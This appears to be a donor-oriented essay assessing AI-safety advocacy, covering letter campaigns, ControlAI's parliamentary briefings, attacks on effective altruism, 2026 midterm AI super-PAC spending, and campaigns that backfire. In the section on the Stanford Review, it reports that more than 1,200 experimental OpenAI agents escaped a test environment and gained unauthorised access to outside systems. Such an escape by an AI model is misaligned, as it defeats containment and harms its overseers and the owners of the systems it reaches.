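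Talk of how powerful AI will be can also backfire by prompting people to build it or to race China for it, and Dickens believes this has happened before. He wants campaigners to stress that AI could escape human control whoever builds it, because that message gives nobody a reason to build it first. The argument is plausible, but it comes from his reading of the field's history. A survey of the public could not test it, because the people who start AI companies or direct national AI programmes are too few and too unusual for such a survey to represent them.

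Samin's AI Safety and Governance Fund tests messages by running them as online adverts and has built a chatbot that argues for taking AI risk seriously. It tells donors that its approach is working and that its side wins when both sides can present their arguments. Adverts are a cheap way to compare how real people respond to different wordings. But someone who clicks on an advert, or is partly persuaded by a chatbot, may have forgotten about it a month later. Donors should ask the fund for results from a follow-up survey that includes people who never saw the adverts.

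Dickens gave the fund $10,000 in 2024 because he expected a lot of testing for little money, but he was less sure about its chatbot and did not give again in 2025. He also doubts that testing helps the most skilled communicators, who may already sense which wording will work. Long conversations with legislators, possibly the most valuable kind of communication, are hard to test.

Estimates for videos face a similar difficulty. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, compares channels by minutes watched per dollar spent, adjusted for the audience and the quality of the message. Watch time is measured, but the adjustments are the reviewers' opinions, and nobody knows how many minutes it takes to change what a viewer does. Such a comparison can help a donor choose between two similar channels, but not between a channel and a march or a letter campaign.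 Dickens declined to rank video projects for much the same reason.

### What is a letter to a legislator worth?

Letter campaigns have better evidence behind them than most advocacy, though not much of it. Dickens, in *Writing Your Representatives*, found two experiments in which researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from the public about a bill. In New Hampshire, about three emails each made legislators 20 percentage points more likely to vote for it. In Michigan, 22 or more phone calls each made them 12 points more likely.

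A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and presumably gets little mail, which may explain how as few as three emails could have such an effect. Members of the US Congress, by contrast, received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, and Dickens guesses that they now receive about 3,000.

To estimate how many messages it takes to change a result, Dickens combined the effect of a message on one legislator, the number of legislators and the chance that a small shift in votes would be decisive. The Michigan experiment gives a simplified version of the sum. If 22 calls are worth 12 points, each call is worth about 0.55 points. In a chamber of 110 members, the size of Michigan's House, the calculation would be:

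110 members × 1 point ÷ 0.55 points per call = 200 calls to move every member by one point

200 calls ÷ 1% chance that a one-point shift changes the result = 20,000 calls per changed result

The 1% is an assumption. Dickens used congressional records to estimate how often a shift would matter, and cautiously assumed weaker effects than the experiments had found. For Congress, he scaled the answer up for the larger population and doubled it because so many other people are trying to influence federal politicians. These were his median estimates.

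| Legislature | Messages to change one result | Cost | 90% range for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| California | Not given | $3.1 million | $220,000 to $27 million |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The cost is about $26 a message, but this depends heavily on the value Dickens gave to volunteers' time. Donors pay for the organisers but not for that time, so a campaign could cost them much less.

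The model implies that 19,000 messages have about a 1% chance of changing a result in Congress. If PauseAI US's 5,000 or so calls and emails had all concerned one bill, they would have had roughly a 0.26% chance of deciding it. For a law worth 100 units, as in the earlier example, that is about a quarter of a unit of expected impact, which may still justify the effort of a few thousand short messages.

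Even these figures may be too generous. The Michigan researchers made 65 calls to some legislators, and those calls had no more effect than 22 or 33. If the first few messages have most of the effect, a campaign's later spending will buy less influence. Later messages might do nothing, or even annoy the staff who answer them. The experiments also covered just two bills, in states where a legislator's office is far less busy than a US senator's.

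The table also suggests that a campaign would achieve more for the same money in a state legislature. Changing a result in Congress costs about 19 times as much as changing one in California, and Dickens thinks federal law matters more than state law, but less than ten times as much. PauseAI US nonetheless ran its main 2025 letter campaigns at the federal level, including one for the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Dickens still thought these might be the group's most important work, because nobody else was organising letters about specific AI bills.

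#### Are professional lobbyists better?

Lobbyists told Dickens that politicians listen to them more than to ordinary voters. But in a Congressional Management Foundation survey, congressional staff ranked personal letters from voters above lobbyists, and lobbyists above form letters. Both groups had an incentive to answer as they did.

The only lobbying experiments that Dickens cites, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, found no significant effect on legislators' positions. But they involved just three lobbyists, who met each legislator only once or twice, and lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships that take years to build. So donors have slightly better evidence for letters than for lobbying, but little reason to think letters are the better investment.

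### How much credit can campaigners claim?

ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament has produced the clearest results of any AI-safety advocacy. It began briefing lawmakers in September 2024 and asked them to support a statement about the risk of extinction. When its staff first showed the statement to MPs and parliamentary aides, they were told that nobody would sign anything that used the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140 Lawmakers on the Threat*, an account by one of ControlAI's staff.

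The lawmakers who signed in support of ControlAI's campaign would probably not have done so without ControlAI, since there would have been nothing to sign. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reported that one in three of the lawmakers the organisation briefed agreed to support the campaign. That is impressive, but lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the rate may fall as the campaign reaches those who care less.

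The effect of the signatures is harder to judge. A politician can endorse the statement's first sentence without promising to do anything, because it only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, and said it was possible to "go home very aware" and still not know. ControlAI has since begun asking for a ban on superintelligence. It also acknowledges that other events have helped change opinion in Parliament. A donor can give ControlAI most of the credit for the coalition, but should wait for a law or a government commitment before crediting it with changing policy.

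The campaign is some evidence against the fear that talking frankly about extinction makes politicians unwilling to engage. Over 100 politicians from several parties publicly accepted its message, which they would not have done if they had thought it would make them look ridiculous. We can't tell from the account how many others quietly decided that AI safety was a fringe cause.

#### The ban on state AI laws

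In May 2025, PauseAI US asked its supporters to write to Congress against the ten-year moratorium that the Senate later struck out. The group was one small part of the opposition, which Leicht describes in *The Flood* as an "almost impossibly broad" alliance that included child-safety groups, labour unions and right-wing populists. Most of its members cared little about extinction from AI and would have fought the moratorium anyway.

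A 99 to 1 vote can follow a closer contest, because politicians like to join the winning side once the outcome is clear. The letters might have mattered while some senators were undecided. But if Dickens's model is roughly right, a few thousand messages would have had only a small chance of deciding even a close federal vote. PauseAI US can reasonably say that it helped, but a donor should count the campaign as good practice in organising and give it very little credit for the result.

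Groups in a broad alliance can easily each claim full credit for the same victory. If ten organisations each tell their donors that they defeated a bill, the donors may together pay for ten victories when there was only one. An alliance this large would probably still have won if any one member had not taken part.

### Did campaigns make the public worry about AI?

Most Americans already wanted AI regulated before the protest groups existed, so the groups cannot have created that majority. In a 2022 poll by MITRE and Harris, 82% said AI should be regulated. In August 2023, when PauseAI was only a few months old, YouGov found that 52% wanted much more regulation and another 26% wanted somewhat more.

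Protests and campaigns may have made the issue more urgent. In another YouGov poll from 2023, respondents worried that AI could cause human extinction but ranked it only sixth among possible causes. Dickens sees this as a reason to protest, because protests show politicians that some voters care enough to give up their free time. A campaign that moved AI from sixth place to second would have achieved something even if the number of worried people stayed the same.

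But a rise in concern would not show that campaigners were responsible. Over the same years, hundreds of millions of people began to use AI, some feared for their jobs, and news organisations reported on systems that had misbehaved. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the federal government to act. Any of these could have alarmed more people than a march of 300 people did.

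Public concern also increases campaigning, because some people who become worried about AI join PauseAI or write to Congress. Membership and concern would therefore rise together even if the groups persuaded nobody. Mistaking correlation for causation can also make campaigns look more harmful than they are. If trust in AI-safety groups fell after a protest, the cause might be a news story from the same week or a rival's advertising.

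Campaigners could learn more by copying the experiments on letters. A group that plans to brief 200 legislators could randomly choose 100 to brief first, then compare the two halves' statements and votes before contacting the rest. It could also randomly choose which towns see its adverts and survey people in all of them. Either test could reveal a backfire as well as a success, provided the group publishes the result either way.

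## Does campaign money provoke a political backlash?

Since at least 2023, critics have attacked the funders of AI-safety work, and by late 2026 some of those critics were in the US government. They usually point to who gave the money, how few donors there are and what else those donors own. But the largest wave of attacks followed a sudden rise in public concern rather than a rise in spending, so more careful donors could probably have prevented only some of the attacks.

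### The first attacks on the funders

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms and towards licensing rules that might protect the leading AI companies from competition. Scientific societies have long paid for fellows in Congress, but this arrangement attracted attention because a single foundation with strong views on AI was paying for so many of the people who advised on it.

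Critics also linked the fellows to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a group whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many effective altruists later took up AI safety, some of them inside the leading AI companies. In a 2024 survey, 70% of the movement's members leaned left, which makes it an easy target for a Republican administration.

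David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he cited Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and put the donors' total giving at more than $1 billion. The funding is concentrated, but that doesn't show that the distrust is artificial, since most Americans already wanted AI regulated before the protest groups existed.

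Weiss-Blatt's map of the field's funding gives a larger total, $2.879 billion. Neither figure measures campaign spending. The $1 billion includes technical research, because it covers efforts to study existential risk as well as to reduce it. Funding maps can also count the same money twice. If Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute paid for its $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, adding up what each organisation received would count that $200,000 at both. A recipient may also hold a large gift for years before spending it. The map is more useful for showing how many groups depend on the same few people.

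### The attacks of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted a public warning about AI. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), while a very similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace their development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

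The administration responded by attacking effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Forlini describes these attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation.

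If so, the attempt had not worked on the public by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But the attacks may do more damage among Republican officials, who have to decide whether to be seen with a group the White House has denounced. Forlini reports fears that the attacks could end quiet progress towards an agreement between the parties on AI rules.

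#### The Stanford Review's investigation

In October the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) begins with an incident, disclosed by OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face on 21 July, in which more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Two days later, members of Congress introduced two AI bills. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling on the government to slow automated AI development. The nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped organise the letter.

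Wang infers coordination from these organisers' personal and financial ties. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an Effective Altruism Forum account since 2015 and was a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, donated to a political committee funded mostly by Public First. Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Wang adds that the sponsors of the two bills had both accepted donations from Anthropic.

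Most of these facts come from public records, and they make it likely that the organisers moved in the same circles. But they are poor evidence of premeditation, because the campaigners did not make OpenAI's agents escape. Donations are also weak evidence of why a legislator introduced a bill two days after the disclosure of a serious breach.

Evidence of this kind would turn up in almost any small field. If one foundation funds half of a field's groups, about a quarter of random pairs of groups will share that funder, even before counting ties through former jobs and forum accounts. One of the ties Wang lists is Adler's past work for the Roots of Progress Institute, but that institute promotes technological progress, which fits poorly with a conspiracy to slow technology down.

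### Who is spreading the attacks?

Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* and found that industry-linked groups helped to spread the September attacks. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to identify dozens of accounts, then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

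Some of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, the White House and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others had ties to Innovation Council Action, which doesn't disclose its donors and is linked to Sacks.

Johnston's analysis is good evidence that industry-linked groups amplified the attacks, but it doesn't show that they started them or that most of the critics were insincere. Johnston searched for attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. Johnston also found critics with no known ties, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype. A sudden burst of similar posts may come from coordination or from many people reacting to the same news, and the burst of support for Coxon could look coordinated too. The analysis appeared in Model Republic, published by The Midas Project, a watchdog that Johnston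 runs and that has its own dispute with OpenAI.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence of payment. It used tracking links to identify more than 80 influencers whom a marketing firm had probably paid to promote articles on AI, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. One post was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI, a group connected to Leading the Future's main donors. The clients behind most of the other campaigns are unknown. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI as well as Anthropic for being "woke", so a single industry plan is unlikely to explain them all.

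Some of the pressure targets particular groups. In April 2026 a bot posing as a reporter asked Encode for an interview. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* traced the request to an AI-generated news site that criticised opponents of the AI industry, and found links between the site and a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future.

#### Legal pressure

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Musk, who was trying to stop OpenAI from converting into a more conventional company. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing the critics. Both groups denied that he was. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

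Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case, so OpenAI had some reason to ask who was paying for it. It is much harder to see why the company needed Encode's messages about a state bill. The Midas Project had not taken part in the case, and Johnston said insurers refused to cover the group after the subpoena.

A large company can afford a legal dispute much more easily than a nonprofit with a handful of staff. Even a group that has done nothing wrong may have to pay a lawyer and spend weeks searching its files. Donors to groups that confront AI companies should therefore expect part of their money to go on legal advice and insurance.

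### Did voters punish either side in 2026?

The November 2026 midterms were the first general election in which both sides spent heavily. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counted $72.3 million of election spending by AI-focused super PACs. Industry-backed committees spent $27.9 million, while committees that favour safety rules or want to curb the power of AI companies spent $44.4 million, nearly 60% more. The second group includes Public First's network and two newer committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whose backers include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

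#### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, lost it in June to Micah Lasher. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. That was 42% of what the two networks spent in all the primaries. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's share at $8.2 million, which implies that Public First's network spent about $13 million supporting Bores, more than Leading the Future spent opposing him.

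Leading the Future gained little from its victory, because Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores thought all the money had made AI a more prominent political issue.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress. Weeks before the vote, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing him. His opponent, Connie Chan, had the endorsement of Nancy Pelosi, who was giving up the seat (CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026)). Both candidates were Democrats, so the national swing to their party cannot explain his win. But Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost ten years and might well have won without the money.

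#### The other races

Public First's other results followed party lines. Gage lists four Democrats it supported, including Wiener, who all won, and five Republicans, only one of whom won. The same network funded candidates from both parties, so these results seem to reflect a good year for Democrats more than the network's money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres, but that anger is more about electricity bills and water than extinction.

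Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That description is too strong, given that all three losing candidates were Republicans.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates in the general election, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. The groups' combined count is 11 because both targeted Jon Husted, an Ohio senator. If each candidate had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 11% of the time. With a 90% chance each, all ten would lose about 35% of the time. A national swing affects all the races together, which makes ten losses even more likely.

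Committees can also raise their win rate by backing candidates who are already favoured to win. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC claimed success in about 92% of its races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donor who is told a committee's win rate should ask for its win rate in competitive races.

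#### What can one election show?

The election disproved the claim that money from the safety side always makes candidates lose, since several who received it won, and the claim that the industry can buy any result it wants. But one election is not enough to tell how many votes a further $1 million would have gained or lost, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the money. To estimate this effect, a donor would need results from many close races, over several elections and in years that favoured different parties.

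The clearest signs of a backlash involved the industry's campaign money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after the company's staff objected, and a representative of another large donor said he regretted giving. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance experts told him that the committees had probably realised how unpopular AI had become.

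A backlash against AI money could become a problem for the safety side too. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic", and Anthropic, an AI company, has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit. If voters come to distrust all AI money, they may not make an exception for a company that wants more regulation.

### Would a different strategy provoke less opposition?

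Some supporters of AI safety think the movement's own strategy left it exposed. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the approach that had worked in 2023 was obsolete. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, so the experts who explained it to them could also influence their conclusions. Britain's AI Safety Institute and the first international safety summit came out of such conversations. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and their aides could quickly find out which side an expert had taken over SB 1047.

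Leicht thought the movement had no other way to make politicians act. Voters agreed with it in polls but cared more about other things. No party had adopted its programme, although Republicans associated it with Democrats. Its proposals were also too costly to pass quietly with support from both parties. Leicht was no more hopeful about groups that appeal to the public, writing that their few efforts had either backfired or come from fringe actors with little message discipline.

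The essay warns against two tempting responses. One is to rename AI safety "AI security" but keep the same proposals, a change of label that officials would soon notice. The other is to accept "poisoned wins", such as a flawed state law or an alliance with environmentalists against data centres. Opponents could then blame the safety movement for everything unpopular its allies had done.

One commenter on the essay replied that AI security is a different argument from AI safety, not just a new name for it, because it concerns harm that might be done to us rather than harm we might do to others. The commenter thought only the security argument would persuade governments to cooperate. Another commenter supported Leicht with an example from the 1950s, when scientists used their expertise to argue for a ban on nuclear tests. Equally qualified scientists publicly disagreed, which made both groups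 seem less objective.

Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is more optimistic about the same problem, though she does not address Leicht directly. Her *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends making better arguments to politicians and the public, and proposing measures that also serve governments' other goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks. She insists that these benefits must be genuine. She also wants groups to draft policies now in case political interest suddenly rises.

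Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Leicht underestimated how quickly voters would come to care. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the administration's attacks and the defeats of Public First's Republicans suggest he was right that the safety movement would suffer for its association with the left. It is too early to say whether the alliances against data centres were poisoned wins. They did well in the 2026 elections, but they may also have made it harder for Republicans to support AI safety.

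Whittlestone's advice to prepare looks good after September 2026, when lawmakers suddenly wanted proposals. But a group that has a bill or an open letter ready when a crisis comes may look to a hostile journalist as if it had planned the whole thing. This risk hardly justifies giving up on draft policies, but it is a reason to publish them early and under the group's own name.

### Which attacks should count against a group?

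As with other harms, a donor should count only the backlash that depends on which group gets the money. Suppose political attacks will reduce the field's impact by 20 units whichever groups donors support, and funding a group with secret backers would reduce it by another 3. The donor should count only the 3 units against that group.

| Source of the backlash | Example | A reason to prefer another group? |
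|---|---|---|
| The group's conduct | PauseAI US's misleading flyer; the Stop AI founders' remarks about violence | Yes |
| Hidden or concentrated funding | Politico's story about Horizon's fellows | Yes, if the other group is more open or has more varied funders |
| Opposition to a rich industry | Leading the Future's spending against Bores | No, if both groups want similar rules |

Attacks often have more than one of these causes. Sacks had a fair point about concentrated funding, but he would probably have opposed a campaign for strict regulation whoever paid for it. The donor has to judge how much milder an attack would have been if the group had behaved better or raised its money differently.

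Moving money from campaigns to research does not avoid the industry's opposition either. One of the nine lines of attack in Johnston's analysis targeted METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares such evaluators to a "censorship industry". The more governments rely on an evaluator, the more its opponents gain by discrediting it. A group that nobody attacks may be well run, or it may have too little influence to be worth attacking.

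#### How much does disclosure help?

The complaints about funding deserve more attention from donors, because donors can do something about them. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* objects that investors in AI companies also fund the institutions that assess those companies, which is sometimes true. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post, gives the example of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and the post reports finding no published policy on conflicts of interest. SaferAI has nonetheless downgraded companies three times, so there is no sign that the money bought good ratings. But SaferAI should tell its readers about the connection so that they don't have to learn of it from a critic.

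Redwood Research faces a similar question. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving helped to start Redwood and still funds it. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after the Hugging Face breach, and a critic could point out that Redwood's main funder also pays for lobbying on AI policy. A second large funder would weaken that complaint and make it easier for Redwood to publish something that Coefficient Giving disliked.

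Both sides of the election campaign also concealed some of their money. Anthropic gave money to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that it not be spent on elections, but this may have little effect if the gifts free up other, anonymous donations for that purpose. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog complained that this broke disclosure rules.

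Openness gives opponents material. Wang found Encode's funders on its own website, so a group that published nothing would have been harder to write about. But a reporter who uncovers a secret donor has a much better story than one who copies a published list, and officials who had trusted the group may feel deceived. Disclosure is probably worth the trouble for any group that asks politicians to trust its advice. The group should disclose who its large donors are, what share of its budget each provides, and what investments they hold in AI companies. Anonymity is reasonable for a donor who makes a small gift, but a poor idea for one who funds half of a lobbying group's budget.

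## Can a campaign get what it wants and still do harm?

A campaign can do harm even if nobody dislikes it. Someone who hears that AI will be enormously powerful may decide to build it first. A legislature may pass exactly the law a group asked for, and that law may make matters worse. These harms belong in the expected-impact formula like any others, but they are easy to miss because the group will usually report them as successes.

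McLean (2024) describes interviews with 17 AI-safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewees discussed the field's mistakes and how their own preferred plans might backfire. One, Adam Gleave, thought the field had quite possibly harmed the world. The sample was small, and nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised the organisation.

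### Warnings that speed AI up

MIRI's early warnings are the usual example of attention that backfired. Dickens writes that the warnings appear to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI. He believes OpenAI has greatly increased existential risk, and that its founding could turn out to be the worst event in history if it builds the AI that kills everyone.

There is good evidence that worries about safety helped create the leading AI companies. McLean notes that safety was a stated reason for founding OpenAI, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said AI safety was a large part of his motivation. Five interviewees thought the existence of these three companies was probably bad. Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

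The evidence about MIRI in particular is thinner. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) mentions that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. That fits the claim, but it doesn't show that Altman would have stayed out of AI if MIRI had kept quiet.

The harm also depends on who would have built AI instead. A commenter on Dickens's 2024 review pointed out that computing would have become cheaper anyway. The commenter imagined a world in which AI was one to five years less advanced and Google, Meta and Baidu led the field, under executives who cared less about safety, but could not say whether that world would be safer. Jamie Bernardi, one of McLean's interviewees, thought OpenAI might even have done good overall, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and made policymakers interested. So warnings quite likely accelerated AI, but it is less certain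 that they made a catastrophe more likely.

#### Can a donor still call this unpredictable?

Dickens does not blame MIRI for OpenAI, because he thinks nobody could have predicted that MIRI's work would do harm in this way. He distrusts groups whose work predictably makes things worse. This is a fair way to assign blame, though the harm was perhaps less surprising than he suggests. If an organisation tells ambitious technologists that superintelligence will decide the future, some of them will want to build it themselves. MIRI's own founder started out with that aim.

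Donors today cannot claim ignorance of this risk. By the time of McLean's interviews, Ajeya Cotra was complaining that some MIRI researchers kept their results secret, partly because they feared that publishing would create hype and attract investment. Campaigners now know about the risk and have a prominent example of it.

A predictable harm can still be small. When Altman and others founded OpenAI, few wealthy people took human-level AI seriously, and persuading one of them could lead to a new company. Investors in AI companies now know how powerful the technology could become, and they will learn nothing new from another march. The danger is greater with powerful people who have not yet thought much about AI, such as the head of a defence ministry without a large AI programme.

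Cotra compared AI developers to drivers in fog, with gold scattered along the road and spikes and a cliff ahead. She would clear the fog even though the cars would then go faster, because otherwise they would hit the spikes or drive off the cliff. She was discussing research that improves people's understanding of AI, but the comparison also applies to campaigns. A briefing that describes only AI's rewards will speed up development without helping developers avoid the dangers. Donors can ask to see the material a group gives to officials and check how much of it concerns AI's power and how much concerns losing control of it. They can also ask whether anyone the group briefed later funded or started an AI project.

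### Appeals to national rivalry

The AI Policy Network lobbies the US Congress for AI safety regulation. Dickens thought its website showed proper concern about misaligned AI, but he disliked its warning that "if an adversarial nation beats the U.S. to AGI", that country could reshape the world order against American interests. He thought the warning seemed to encourage an arms race, although he doubted that the writers wanted one.

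The Network could reasonably reply that members of Congress already worry about China and will not listen to a group that ignores it. If AI becomes as powerful as campaigners expect, it matters which government controls it. Fear of a rival can also win support for useful laws, such as restrictions on exporting AI chips, which Dickens himself favours because they would make it easier to regulate how people use the chips. A speaker can also start from national security and then turn to other concerns. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to a policy audience, the speaker says that AGI matters more than competition with China.

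The same premise can also support the opposite request. *AGI Memo* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, describes an intense competition in which the United States has the better models but China is more organised in its pursuit of AGI. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the United States "must win" and that only American leadership can realistically stop the spread of superintelligence. Even Anthropic, a company that stresses safety, makes part of this case in *2028* (2026), which calls it essential for America and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. A legislator who accepts the premise from a safety group may find it a better argument for building AI faster than for regulating it.

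Experts also dispute the premise. According to CNAS (2026), a country that built AGI first would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who disagree about whether the race itself is the greatest danger. In his 2024 review, Dickens called the claim that China will otherwise build AI the strongest argument for pressing ahead, but he was 90% confident that it was wrong.

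A group can't avoid the problem entirely by never mentioning China. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a push for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries. Ben Cottier, another of McLean's interviewees, feared that regulation might slow careful countries and let a reckless one build AGI first.

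Donors should read a group's policy requests alongside its rhetoric. The AI Policy Network's passage would be much more worrying if it were used to support a bill to fund AGI than one to restrict it. The passage alone is a reason to question the Network about its lobbying, but not enough to show that the group does more harm than good.

### Laws that are too weak

Dickens thought the state laws sponsored by Scott Wiener and Alex Bores were a step in the right direction but far too weak to prevent extinction. He listed the usefulness of weak regulation among his open questions.

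Whether winning a weak law does good or harm depends largely on how it affects the chance of a stronger one. Suppose a weak law is worth 1 unit by itself, and a strong law worth 100 units has a 10% chance of passing. If legislators decide that they have dealt with AI and the chance of the strong law falls to 8%, the weak law does 1 unit of harm overall. If the weak law instead builds support and the chance rises to 12%, it is worth 3 units.

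Dickens gives several reasons to expect weak laws to help. Protecting whistleblowers and making companies report problems could reveal dangerous behaviour, which might make people more concerned. Monitoring computing power would make it easier to shut AI systems down later. If the United States, China and the European Union each had their own rules, they might find it easier to agree on a treaty.

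Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms and do less of the work that would reduce the danger. David Krueger told McLean that a law may achieve little if people do not consider it legitimate, citing drivers who routinely break speed limits.

A law that gives officials information or powers they would need for stricter rules is a better bet than one that only requires companies to publish a policy. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, recommends tracing a proposal's effects through possible scenarios, because some proposals that look excellent at first fail this test. A donor can apply the test to a group's favourite bill. If a company found that its new system could help someone make a biological weapon, would the bill require the company to tell anyone, and could whoever it told stop the release?

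Campaigners can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting anything less than a ban. Evan Hubinger, another interviewee, thought Conjecture had done this by opposing responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise stronger safeguards as their systems become more capable.

### Laws that are hard to lift

A strict law could remain in force after researchers have learned how to make AI safe. Dickens called this a real concern in 2024 but thought the risk was worth taking. He compared AI with nuclear power, which the United States largely stopped developing in the 1990s because of onerous rules, although the country had recently opened a new plant. The comparison suggests that an overly strict AI law might eventually be relaxed, but perhaps too late for someone who hopes for a cure within 20 years.

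Bostrom describes how a temporary pause might become permanent. Each time it was due to end, leaders might decide to wait a little longer. The people in charge might also always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks an international ban is especially likely to last, because no country would be left developing the technology. He also expects a ban to be harder to lift if it results from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. This is a risk for donors to protest groups, because the public anger that helps pass a ban could later help prevent its repeal.

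A pause could also do harm by coming too early, because people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Bostrom would prefer a short pause once AGI exists but before its full deployment, when researchers could test the actual system. Three of McLean's interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it. Nora Belrose, one of the opponents, thought a pause would leave safety researchers with only weak models to study, push development underground and make progress more sudden when the pause ended.

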